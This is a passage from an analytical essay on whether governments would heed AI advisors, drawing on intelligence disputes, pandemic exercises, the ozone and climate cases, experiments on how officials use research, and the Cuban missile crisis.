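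In more recent disputes, both sides have claimed to be defending intelligence from politics. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, Michael Collins. Weeks earlier the council had judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, contradicting a claim that the Trump administration had used to justify deportations. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence, while Democrats in Congress said she was punishing analysts for an unwelcome finding. That August the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Jeffrey Kruse. Kruse's agency had estimated in a preliminary assessment that American air strikes set Iran's nuclear programme back by only months, whereas President Donald Trump said they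 had obliterated it. The Pentagon gave no detailed public reason, though officials told reporters that Hegseth had lost confidence in Kruse. Senator Mark Warner accused the administration of treating intelligence as a test of loyalty. Whatever the motives, other analysts could see that each dismissal followed a finding that contradicted the administration. An AI advisor would have no career to lose, but a government that disliked its findings could switch to another system.

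### Pandemic exercises

British ministers rehearsed for a pandemic a little over three years before COVID-19. Exercise Cygnus, which Public Health England ran from 18 to 20 October 2016, placed more than 950 participants in the seventh week of an imaginary influenza outbreak. In the scenario, the disease could affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths, and the government had ordered a vaccine that had not yet arrived. The Health Secretary chaired one of four simulated meetings of the government's emergency committee, so the warning reached a senior minister directly.

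Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some plans referred to organisations that no longer existed, and some arrangements were unwritten and known only to staff who had dealt with the 2009 swine flu. Nobody had a good idea how the public would react to mass burials or rationed treatment. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could support them.

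The UK government states in *About Exercise Cygnus* that it accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on every one. According to an official analysis published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), a subcommittee of the National Security Council commissioned a programme of work on pandemic flu in February 2017, which was informed by the Cygnus lessons but did not match them item for item. Yet the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, concluded in her *Chair's statement* (2024) that the country's civil emergency planning had failed its citizens. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. The Cygnus organisers had suggested reviewing it, but it was outdated when COVID-19 came, and the government abandoned it without applying or adapting it.

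Both accounts can be true, because a department can accept a recommendation, assign it to a board and still not be ready. Ministers received the Cygnus advice and nobody seems to have disputed it, but the government did not carry all of it out. Hallett found that turnover among ministers and civil servants had erased the memory of earlier exercises, according to Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry*. An AI advisor could help a good deal here, because it would not change jobs and could remind each new minister which of the 22 recommendations were unfinished.

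But finishing them all would not have been enough. The exercise concerned influenza, and its scenario began in week seven, when participants were mostly managing the demand for treatment. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reported that the inquiry criticised British planning for concentrating on the effects of a disease rather than on preventing its spread. A scenario that began in week seven could do little to expose that flaw. The inquiry also thought groupthink was a systemic weakness, and an advisor from outside the group, human or machine, might have asked what would happen with a different virus.

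The United States held a comparable exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. The scenario was an influenza pandemic that started in China and killed 586,000 Americans. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, and they learned that the country could not manufacture enough protective equipment. Health officials had a draft report by October, about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases of COVID-19. That was too little time to build many factories, even if the government had acted on every finding immediately.

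Pillar thinks warnings of this kind rarely lead to expensive action. Americans "do not do expensive, risky things just based on warning", he said, and act only after a disaster. His example was New Orleans, where the government saved money on flood protection despite many predictions that a hurricane would flood the city, then provided $60 billion after Hurricane Katrina struck. One likely reason is that voters care little about preparation.

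### Ozone and carbon dioxide

Governments did act early on one environmental warning. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere and let more ultraviolet light through. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the main CFCs. Industrial countries were to halve their use by the end of the century. Governments signed the protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

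In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers told him that burning fossil fuels could noticeably change the climate by 2000. They discussed offsetting the warming, for instance by spreading reflective particles over the oceans, but did not propose burning less fuel. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 3°C, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Governments did not agree on binding limits on emissions until the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which the United States never ratified.

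Charney's range was wide, but uncertainty had not prevented action on ozone. The costs and benefits of acting on the two problems were very different. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. American officials also calculated that the United States would gain from a treaty even if they counted only benefits to Americans, chiefly fewer skin cancers. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied most of the world's energy, and much of the benefit of burning less would go to other countries and later generations.

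More accurate climate forecasts in 1979 would therefore have helped less than a cheap replacement for coal. This case is more encouraging for AI than the Iraq case, because a system that could design better solar cells or batteries would change what leaders wanted to do without having to persuade them. It would not help with problems for which no cheap substitute exists, or with decisions that leaders must make before one can be built.

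### What case histories leave out

These cases are all well known because something went badly wrong or, with ozone, unusually well. Historians and official inquiries rarely examine ordinary successes. Jervis (2006), in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures*, writes that if Iraq had turned out to have active weapons programmes, few people would have noticed that the agencies had been overconfident or had failed to question their assumptions. Good decisions can also come from bad estimates. Jervis notes that in June 1940 Winston Churchill used estimates of German strength even more faulty than those of Iraqi weapons to help persuade his colleagues to fight on.

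Advice that leaders follow quietly is also easy to miss. Pillar points out that warnings about al-Qaeda led to years of diplomatic, military and intelligence work by the Clinton administration, and that readers of a later history were surprised to learn of it. People forget false alarms too. In 1976 President Gerald Ford took his health advisers' warning seriously, and more than 40 million Americans received a vaccine against a swine flu pandemic that never came. A list of ignored warnings that came true therefore does not show how often leaders ignore good advice. Researchers would also need to count the warnings that leaders followed and the ones that proved false.

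Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor*, a 1962 study of the Japanese attack, gives the best-known version of this point. American officials had plenty of signs that an attack was coming, which she called signals, but they had much more noise, meaning information that pointed to other targets or to nothing at all. The reports that mattered were easy to pick out only after the attack.

An advisor that is usually right can still raise mostly false alarms when few warnings are true. If a government receives 100 warnings, of which 5 are true, an advisor that flags 90 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones will flag, on average, 4.5 true warnings and 9.5 false ones. Only 32 per cent of the 14 flagged warnings are true. A leader who has heard many of this advisor's alarms will remember that most came to nothing.

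If an advisor caught 99 per cent of true threats but still flagged 10 per cent of false ones, the share of its alarms that were real would rise only to 34 per cent. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the advisor caught 90 per cent of true threats and flagged only 1 per cent of false ones, 83 per cent of its alarms would be real. Superhuman judgement could therefore make the greatest difference to whether leaders believe a warning by reducing false alarms. The gain is smaller for very rare events. If only 1 warning in 1,000 is true, an advisor that catches 99 per cent of true threats and flags 1 per cent of false ones will still be wrong in about ten of every eleven alarms.

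Alarms can be worth acting on even when most of them are false. If acting would certainly prevent the disaster, acting on a 32 per cent chance is worthwhile on average whenever it costs less than 32 per cent of the damage. For a pandemic or a nuclear war, that would justify a great deal of spending. But every false alarm hurts the leader's own political standing.

Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable because better analysis can only partly remove their causes. In his view, the leaders who receive intelligence, rather than the analysts who produce it, usually make the most damaging mistakes. An agency that has missed an attack can lower its threshold for warning, but it will then raise more false alarms, and leaders will pay less attention to the next warning. A more accurate advisor could catch more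 threats without raising more false alarms, but it would do less to prevent leaders' own mistakes.

Successful warnings can also damage an advisor's reputation. Suppose the leader acts on all 14 alarms and prevents every real disaster among them. He then sees 14 alarms, 14 expensive responses and no disasters, just as he would have if every alarm had been false. To earn his trust, the advisor would need a record of forecasts about events the government was not trying to prevent.

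## How officials use research: interviews, citation records and experiments

Since the 1970s, social scientists have studied how officials use research in everyday government. Most of the decisions they study are small, such as whether to send taxpayers a reminder letter. But there are many such decisions, and an experiment that gives evidence to only some officials can show what those officials would have done without it.

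### What officials say about research

In 1975 the psychologist Nathan Caplan and his colleagues published an interview study of how senior US federal officials used social science. Caplan argued that officials did not use more of it because they and researchers form "two communities", with different values, rewards and languages. Researchers build their reputations by being careful and original, and can spend years on one question, while officials need answers by a deadline, about things their departments could do. If Caplan was right, governments mainly lack people who can translate between the two.

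The sociologist Carol Weiss pointed out that "using" research can mean several things. In instrumental use, a finding settles a decision, as when a ministry drops a job-training scheme because a trial showed it helped nobody find work. In conceptual use, research slowly changes how officials see a problem. A minister who has never read a study of addiction may still have come to think of it as an illness rather than a crime, and that will affect many of his decisions. In political use, people who have already made up their minds cite research against their opponents.

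Political use doesn't count as following advice, but conceptual use can. Conceptual use is hard to detect because nobody can identify when a changed outlook altered a decision. It could matter a great deal with AI, because a minister who talked through every problem with the same system might gradually adopt its way of seeing them, even if he rejected most of its specific recommendations.

In 2014 Kathryn Oliver and colleagues reviewed studies of what keeps policymakers from using evidence. People often reported that they could not get relevant research or that it arrived too late, and that good relationships with researchers helped. An AI advisor would remove most of these obstacles, because it would be available at any hour and would answer an official's question in the official's own terms. If these were the main obstacles, it would be fairly safe to assume that leaders would act on an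 aligned AI's advice.

Most of these studies, though, rely on what people say about themselves. An official knows if a report arrived after the vote, but he is less likely to notice that he dismissed one because he disliked its conclusion, and even less likely to tell an interviewer.

### What Congress and think tanks cite

Citations are evidence that does not depend on officials' memories or honesty. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) matched about 49,000 documents from US congressional committees and 191,000 from think tanks with a clear ideology to the scientific papers they cited. Both groups came to cite science more often. Fewer than 20 per cent of documents cited any in 1995, and more than 35 per cent did by 2020.

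Documents from congressional committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited on average 196 more papers in the next two-year Congress. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.

The parties also cited different papers. Among papers with at least two citations in committee documents, 31 per cent were cited by both parties. Furnas and colleagues calculated that the figure would have been 59 per cent if partisanship had made no difference. Part of the reason is that the parties care about different issues, but the overlap was about as low when the researchers compared documents with nearly identical titles. One such pair, on the minimum wage, came from the left-leaning Urban Institute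 and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute. The two documents cited 62 papers between them and had only one in common. The Urban Institute cited several papers on how a minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost only papers on jobs and labour supply.

Each institute may have described its own papers accurately. A superhuman advisor could easily have given both a fair summary of all 62 papers, but an organisation that opposes a higher minimum wage has little use for a fair summary. This is large-scale selective use of research, and it isn't caused by a lack of access.

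Distrust may explain some of the gap. Furnas and colleagues also surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional staff, civil servants and lobbyists. Among the Democrats, 96 per cent trusted scientists at least partially to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 per cent of the Republicans. Scientists in the United States are mostly Democrats, and they may do more research on questions that Democrats want answered. Republicans might therefore cite less research partly because less of it addresses their questions.

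Citations are better evidence of selective use of research than of whether anyone followed its advice, because a committee can cite a paper that changed no votes or act on one it never cites. Many of the committee documents are hearing transcripts and witness statements, so the citations often come from witnesses rather than politicians.

Some research does reach both parties. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) found that both parties had cited 6.7 per cent of the papers studied, about half the share expected by chance. On average, these papers had 63 times as many scientific citations as a typical paper in their field, compared with about 35 times for papers that only one party had cited. They were also older, which suggests that both parties tend to accept research after other scientists have had time to test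 it. Scientists would not have had that time with an AI's answer to a problem that appeared last month.

Papers cited by both parties were most common in economics, public finance and the cost of health care, and rare in environmental governance, race and gender. Furnas said in Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers* that Democrats and Republicans have different goals for tax policy but cite some of the same economists. Both need to know how much money a tax will raise. Even in economics, the overlap was about half of what chance would produce.

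### How officials weigh a finding

Experiments can separate what officials believe from what they choose to cite. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Brazilian mayors are in some ways a good stand-in for heads of government, because voters elect them directly and they have considerable power over preschools, primary education and preventive health care.

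In the first experiment, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. The researchers then offered each of them the result of a real trial of such a programme in exchange for lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average, officials were willing to give up tickets worth about $36, under the researchers' assumptions about the tickets' value. Most officials received the result however little they bid, so the researchers could also see how it affected people who had not been keen to know.

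On average the officials moved their estimates towards the trial's result, although about a quarter did not change theirs. They showed little sign of motivated reasoning, as they gave no extra weight to good news about the programme or to results that confirmed what they already thought, though the experiment was too small to rule out modest biases.

They were less good at judging how much a finding should count. The ideal is roughly a weighted average:

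new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × trial result

The weight w should grow with the size of the trial. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise scores by 10 points, and his opinion deserves as much weight as data on 130 children. He then learns of a trial in which scores rose by 30 points. If the trial had 130 children, like a Jamaican one the researchers used, w is 130 ÷ (130 + 130), or 0.5, and he should now expect 20 points. If it had 1,420, like another from Colombia, w is 1,420 ÷ (1,420 + 130), or 0.92, and he should expect about 28. (The scores are invented, and the calculation ignores differences between countries.) The Brazilian officials did change their expectations more for large trials, but by less than Hjort and colleagues roughly calculated they should.

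Other officials have weighed evidence less well. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank with researchers, policymakers and people who run development programmes. Before seeing results, the policymakers had higher expectations of the programmes than the other two groups did, and were more certain of their predictions, despite saying they knew less about the programmes. Unlike the Brazilians, participants gave more weight to good news than to bad. They also took little notice of confidence intervals, the ranges that show how precise an estimate is.

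This last habit would waste part of what a superhuman advisor offers. If two advisors give different estimates and a minister ignores how much confidence each deserves, he will treat a very reliable estimate and a poor one much alike. He would need another reason to prefer the better advisor, such as its track record.

Officials are also fairly insensitive to how much good a policy does. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US government employees to value hypothetical programmes. The sample was 192 employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. When a programme's impact rose by 1 per cent, the value they gave it rose by only 0.33 per cent. If that relationship held over a wide range, a programme that did ten times as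 much good would seem only about twice as valuable (10 to the power 0.33 is 2.1). Employees who reported more experience with evaluations were no more sensitive to impact, according to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*.

Toma and Bell then tried two aids, one that showed programmes side by side and one that combined several features of a programme's impact into a single number. The aids raised the figure from 0.33 to 0.53, at which a programme ten times as good would seem about 3.4 times as valuable. They contained no new evidence about whether a programme worked, so at least part of the insensitivity arose because the employees found the information hard to compare. Some insensitivity may still be sensible, because very large claimed effects are often wrong. An AI could provide aids like these for every option at almost no cost. This is probably the clearest improvement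 it could make for officials who want to choose well but struggle with the numbers, and it would not require superhuman judgement.

### From belief to policy

The second Brazilian experiment tested whether new information changes what governments do. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited about half of 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention in Brasília to a 45-minute session on trials showing that more people pay their taxes when they receive a reminder letter. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. Of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32 per cent were sending them. Attending the session raised the chance by 10 percentage points.

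Ten points is a large effect for 45 minutes, but it applies only to the 37.9 per cent of invited mayors who came. Averaged over everyone invited, the effect was about four points (0.379 × 10). The others may never have seen the invitation, or may have preferred to spend the time meeting other politicians. An advisor that mayors could consult from their desks would reach more of them.

The reason the session worked is less clear. The researchers argue that the evidence persuaded the mayors, and they found lasting changes in what mayors and their tax officials believed about the letters. They concede that a recommendation without the evidence might have worked as well. The mayors heard about the letters at a convention run by their national association, so they may have relied more on their trust in the association than on the trials. If so, officials might also adopt advice from an AI with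 a similar reputation even when nobody could follow its reasoning, which would be useful if the advice was good and dangerous otherwise.

The advice was also appealing because the letters cost little and bring in money, which Brazilian municipalities were short of during a fiscal crisis. Mayors who could not run again adopted the letters about as often as those who could, so the prospect of re-election does not seem to explain the result.

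American cities had even more reason to act on research, because they had helped to produce it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services. Most of the trials compared versions of a letter or email, such as one asking people to pay an overdue fine. City staff helped to write the new versions and dealt with political objections before the trial began. On average, the new versions raised the rate of the outcome the city wanted from 15 to about 17 per cent.

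Two to six years later, the cities were using the new version in 27 per cent of cases. Success in the trial made little difference. Cities adopted 30 per cent of the versions that had clearly worked and 25 per cent of the versions that had apparently done worse than the alternative. They adopted larger improvements more often than smaller ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Whether the city had already been sending that kind of letter or email mattered most. Cities kept the new version in 14 of the 21 trials (67 per cent) that changed an existing letter or email. They kept only 6 of the 52 (12 per cent) that were started for the trial, and generally sent nothing in the other cases once the trial ended. The gap was as large for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, so printing and postage cannot explain it. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute it mainly to organisational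 inertia. Changing the wording of an existing letter is easy because the letter already has staff and a place in the calendar, which somebody would have to arrange for a new one.

The cities had asked for this advice and had no evident objection to it. They failed at the last of the four steps, carrying it out, although the policy was very simple. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that if the cities had adopted every version that worked, the trials would have improved the targeted outcomes by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The actual improvement was 0.9 percentage points.

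Asked to choose which of seven things would have helped, city employees put priority from decision-makers near the top, and stronger evidence and simple reminders at the bottom. This suggests that an AI that only gives advice would help little, since better evidence and timely reminders are what it could most easily provide. An AI that could also run the mailing would help more because staff would not have to set it up, though someone senior would still have to authorise it.

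The trials also give a reason to distrust lists of the barriers officials report. Before announcing the results, the researchers asked academics and people who run such trials to predict them. These experts expected existing letters to have an advantage of 11 percentage points over new ones, but the actual advantage was 55 points. They also overestimated how much the strength of the evidence mattered. If these experts misjudged the main obstacle so badly, officials may also be wrong when they explain in interviews why they ignore research.

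### Evidence that politicians dislike

The Brazilian and American measures were uncontroversial. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) tested how politicians respond to evidence on an ideological dispute. It surveyed 954 Danish city councillors, 39 per cent of all those in the country, and used a long-standing argument in Danish politics over whether private companies should provide public services.

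After giving their views on private provision, some of the councillors saw a table of invented figures about two schools. One school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied, and the other had 47 and 9. The second school did better, because 84 per cent of its parents were satisfied, compared with 77 per cent at the first. Councillors could easily miss this, since the first school had more satisfied parents in total. When the table called the schools A and B, about three-quarters of councillors correctly chose the second school, and their politics made no significant difference.

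Other councillors saw the same numbers with the schools labelled public and private, and their answers then depended heavily on their politics. The researchers estimated that councillors whose views matched the correct answer got it right 84 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the version, compared with 38 to 61 per cent for those whose views most strongly opposed it. Guessing would have been right half the time. A parallel experiment on road maintenance gave similar results, although one of its two comparisons was not statistically significant. Ordinary Danes who took the same tests showed a bias of about the same size, so experience in office had not reduced the politicians' bias.

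In another experiment, the councillors compared public and private rehabilitation providers. They saw one, three or five rows of figures, and every row favoured the same provider by about the same margin. When the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and its strongest opponents grew from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five. The researchers had expected more evidence to reduce the influence of ideology.

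This is weaker evidence of a backlash than it may seem. The gap grew mainly because supporters' share of correct answers rose from 77 to 92 per cent, while opponents' changed little. When the public provider did better, the gap grew by a similar amount, but the change was not statistically significant. The additional evidence failed to persuade the councillors who most needed persuading, but the experiment does not show that it made anyone more stubborn.

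A councillor who has watched private schools fail might reasonably doubt one satisfaction survey. Baekgaard and colleagues consider this explanation but think motivated reasoning is more likely, because they had told councillors to judge by the table alone. The councillors also had nothing to lose by answering wrongly. People sometimes use factual survey questions to state an opinion, and councillors might read the same table more carefully before spending a real budget.

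Dahlmann and Petersen are more optimistic about the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they argue that few Danish politicians could keep denying unambiguous evidence for years without losing the credibility they need to win elections. This pressure works slowly, and only if voters notice the evidence and care about it.

An AI advisor would correct the simplest mistake in these experiments by working out the percentages and stating which school had the happier parents, which a councillor could hardly misread. But motivated reasoning also leads people to play down the importance of information that does not support the conclusion they want, as Christensen and Moynihan note. A councillor who opposes private schools can accept that parents there are happier and reply that satisfaction matters less than fairness. He may sincerely believe this, and the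 advisor could not show by calculation that he was wrong.

### Why the mayors and the councillors behaved differently

The Brazilian mayors learned from evidence, while the Danish councillors often misread it. The obvious explanation is that the Danish subject was more partisan. Few politicians have ideological views about reminder letters, and the letters raised money that mayors could spend as they liked. Danish parties disagree about the balance between public and private provision, so a councillor who admits that the other side's schools are better has conceded a political point. American citation records fit this explanation, since the research the two parties cite overlaps more on public finance than on race or the environment.

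Nobody has tested this explanation directly, however, by giving the same politicians evidence on contested and uncontested subjects in the same form. The Brazilian officials estimated the effect of a real programme, while the Danish councillors read puzzling tables about imaginary schools. The Danish results complicate the explanation too, because the councillors were also biased about road maintenance, which is much less controversial than schools. They may have been reacting to the words "public" and "private". If so, a dull subject can become contested once somebody connects it to a party's beliefs.

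The results from the American cities also show that an organisation may not adopt a measure, even a cheap one that nobody objects to, unless it fits something the organisation already does. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and found signs of the same pattern, as the information had a larger effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of communication.

Leaders are therefore most likely to follow an AI advisor when it recommends cheap measures that serve their existing goals and fit into their staff's existing work. Governments make thousands of such decisions, and the gains could be very large. Hjort and colleagues ask why mayors who value research had not already found it themselves. If the reason is that finding and reading it takes too long, AI could help a great deal without persuading anyone of anything unwelcome. But a treaty to limit autonomous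 weapons or slow an arms race would be expensive, would divide parties and would need new organisations to enforce it. The Danish and American results are the better guide to problems like these.

### From town halls to national leaders

Most of the people in these experiments were local officials or civil servants. The Brazilian mayors in the second experiment governed places with between 5,000 and 100,000 inhabitants, and few Danish councillors do the job full time. Many officials declined to take part, and those who agreed may have been more interested in evidence than the rest. National governments do sometimes adopt policies they have tested. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yang in which China's central government extended nationwide 54 per cent of 633 policies it had tried in some regions. But the adoption rate alone does not show whether leaders chose the policies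 that had worked.

The stakes in the experiments were also low, since none asked an official to act on evidence that could lose him his job. This could bias the results in either direction. A leader facing a war or an epidemic has stronger reasons to get the facts right than a councillor filling in a survey, but he also has more to lose by admitting a mistake and more people around him who want a particular answer.

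In all of these studies, the evidence came from human researchers. The Brazilian mayors heard it from a presenter at a meeting of their association, and the American cities had designed their trials with people they knew. Officials might trust an AI less than these sources because they cannot question its motives, or more because it belongs to no party. Several of the experiments took only minutes, whereas a leader would deal with an AI advisor for years and could learn how often it was right.

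Perhaps the largest difference between mayors and national leaders is what they already know. A small-town mayor may never have heard that reminder letters work, so telling him can change his policy. A president has agencies that read research for him and can summon almost any expert in the country. Bush's officials, for instance, already had the warnings about post-war Iraq. If national leaders less often lack information that someone could give them, an AI that supplied it would change their decisions less than the Brazilian results suggest.

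## Government organizations as filters

Presidents and prime ministers get most of their information from government departments and depend on them to carry out decisions. A department can change the advice it passes to leaders and the orders it receives from them, even when everyone in it means well. Much of the research on this starts from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and President Kennedy had to decide how to get them removed.

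### The Cuban missile crisis

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison objected that people usually explain a government's actions as if one person had compared the options and chosen the best. He offered two other explanations. The first is that governments consist of organizations that work by routine. A navy can coordinate thousands of sailors only because they have rehearsed a limited set of procedures, so a leader can choose only among what the navy already knows how to do. The second is that the people who run these organizations bargain with one another, and the result may be a policy none of them intended.

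Allison and Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, developed the point about bargaining. According to Clayton's *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*, they argued that senior officials care most about the health of their own organization, which depends on its influence, missions and capabilities. When Kennedy's first defence budget gave the US Air Force about 4 per cent more money but a smaller share of the total, the Air Force protested.

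On 12 September 1962 a CIA agent in Cuba saw the back of a long-range missile. His report took nine days to reach headquarters. Two days before it arrived, the heads of the intelligence agencies had concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. By 4 October other evidence had persuaded officials to send a U-2 spy plane over the west of the island, but the flight that found the missiles took place ten days later. During those ten days the State Department pressed for a less risky option, such as a drone, and the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilots should fly. They agreed to use Air Force pilots in CIA planes, and the pilots had to learn to fly those planes first.

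Once Kennedy knew about the missiles, he and most of his advisory committee, the ExCom, at first favoured a small, precise air strike on them. The Air Force planned up to 500 sorties against missile sites, airfields and storage depots, and its tactical commander told Kennedy that he could guarantee no more than 90 per cent effectiveness from a small strike. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. By Allison's account, the Air Force had ruled out the small strike without studying it in detail, because it classed the missiles as mobile. Civilian experts found a week later that moving one took six days. The mistake may have been fortunate, since any strike would have killed Soviet soldiers.

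The Navy then ran the blockade according to its own procedures. When Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, asked what would happen if a Soviet captain refused to answer questions, the admiral in charge waved the manual of Navy regulations at him. Allison suspected the Navy had also ignored Kennedy's order to move the blockade line closer to Cuba, though he admitted this was partly speculation.

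### Whether presidents can override their departments

*Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) argues that Allison understated the president's power. A president chooses the heads of the departments, decides who gets to see him and can dismiss anyone who resists. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy relied heavily on his brother Robert, whose official post gave him no claim to a role in it. Kennedy also overruled the ExCom when it decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site that had shot down a U-2. McNamara took a more peaceful line than his generals did. Krasner thought that departments make policy only where the president is not paying attention. He also worried that theories like Allison's gave leaders an excuse for failures such as Vietnam.

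Twenty years later, Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, asked why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss. They found two possible reasons. A subordinate may have allies outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, who can make trouble for the president, or he may know things that the president doesn't. They saw little sign of bargaining in the ExCom, and no evidence that Kennedy had wanted anything other than the blockade he got. They also defended routines, without which the United States could not have photographed the missiles or run a blockade. They argued that an organization that divides a problem among many experts can handle far more than one person could.

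This criticism is persuasive about the choice Kennedy made, but less so about the options he was given. The dispute over the U-2 took place before he knew there was a crisis, but he gave the air strike his full attention. He summoned the Air Force's experts to his living quarters to ask again whether a small strike was possible, and he still got an answer that nobody had properly checked. Other scholars doubt the whole framework. Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book does not explain the crisis.

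Bendor and Hammond also point out that officials who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it will usually try to persuade each other, whereas officials with different goals have to bargain. An AI advisor that everyone trusted could settle many disagreements about how to reach a shared goal, including the one over how long it took to move a missile. It could not have settled whether the Air Force or the CIA should fly the U-2s, because both understood the facts and both wanted the job.

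### Bad news on the way up

Government staff have to decide which information reaches a president. In 1959, before the Soviet Union had sent Cuba any weapons, the CIA already had a five-inch-thick file of reports about missiles there. Nearly everything in such a file is worthless, and the staff who sort it rarely know which detail their superiors would care about.

Sorting also gives officials a chance to soften bad news. Officials dislike telling a superior that his programme is failing, and each one in the chain may tone the message down only slightly. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a disaster at 50 per cent, and each of five levels of management passes on a figure one-fifth lower than the one it received. The minister will read a figure of about 16 per cent (0.5 × 0.8⁵). A warning can therefore lose most of its force without anyone telling a large lie. If the minister tripled every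 figure to compensate, he would overreact to departments that report honestly.

Leaders have long tried to get around this filtering by cultivating contacts at many levels. Bendor and Hammond note that subordinates have the most influence when a president doesn't realise how little he knows, and that a wide network of informants and close attention to a subject both reduce that influence. An AI advisor could act as a very large network of informants. It could read the engineer's original report, and every other department's reports, and tell the minister where the summary differed. In 1962 the CIA needed about two weeks to process what Cuban refugees told it. An AI could probably have done this the same day.

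However, the advisor would need access to the original reports, which the departments hold. A department that did not want a minister to see them could cite secrecy or privacy, sometimes with good reason. Officials who knew the advisor would read everything they wrote might also put less in writing.

### Seventy consents on the way down

In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California, by paying for public works. Hardly anyone opposed the programme, yet it produced few of the jobs that Washington had promised. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 clearances, or points at which an official or organization had to agree before the programme could continue. If each clearance is independent and has probability p of being granted, the chance of getting all 70 is p⁷⁰. At 99 per cent each, the programme succeeds about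 half the time (0.99⁷⁰ = 0.49). At 80 per cent, it succeeds about once in six million attempts. They concluded that people should normally expect new programmes to "fail to get off the ground" (quoted in *Can Implementation Work?*).

But governments do build roads and pay pensions, so the calculation must be wrong somewhere. Bowen (1982) pointed out that an official who is refused can ask again. If each request has an 80 per cent chance of success and the official can make it up to three times, the chance of getting that clearance is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent, and the chance of getting all 70 rises to 57 per cent. Officials can also package clearances together. Seven packages with an 80 per cent chance each would all pass 21 per cent of the time with one attempt at each, and 95 per cent of the time with three. Bowen also dropped the assumption that the clearances are independent, since people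 are more willing to agree to something that others have already approved. She added that officials can cut the policy down so that it needs fewer consents.

*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander 1989) found that the original result depended on its assumptions and that the probabilities had no empirical basis. The same is true of the figures in the more optimistic version. The calculations still show how much depends on why people refuse. If an office turns down a plan because a form is incomplete, a second request will probably succeed. But an office that refuses because the plan would cut its budget will refuse again, so the calculation for repeated attempts no longer applies.

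Persistence also takes time. If officials must seek 70 clearances one after another and each takes two weeks, the process takes 140 weeks, or nearly three years, even if none is refused. That may be acceptable for a harbour, but it would be far too slow for the rapid succession of decisions that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect during an intelligence explosion.

### Would a recorded warning have helped in Wuhan?

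Carl Shulman thinks AI advisors could stop junior officials from hiding problems. *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his example of the start of COVID-19. In it, local officials in Wuhan consult AI advisors instructed to serve the Chinese government as a whole. When unexplained illnesses appear, the advisors tell them to alert national leaders and impose a quarantine. According to the post, the real officials ignored the problem, but doing so with such advice on record would be "a career-ending move". The national government could then have stopped travel out of Wuhan in November or December 2019 and perhaps contained the virus.

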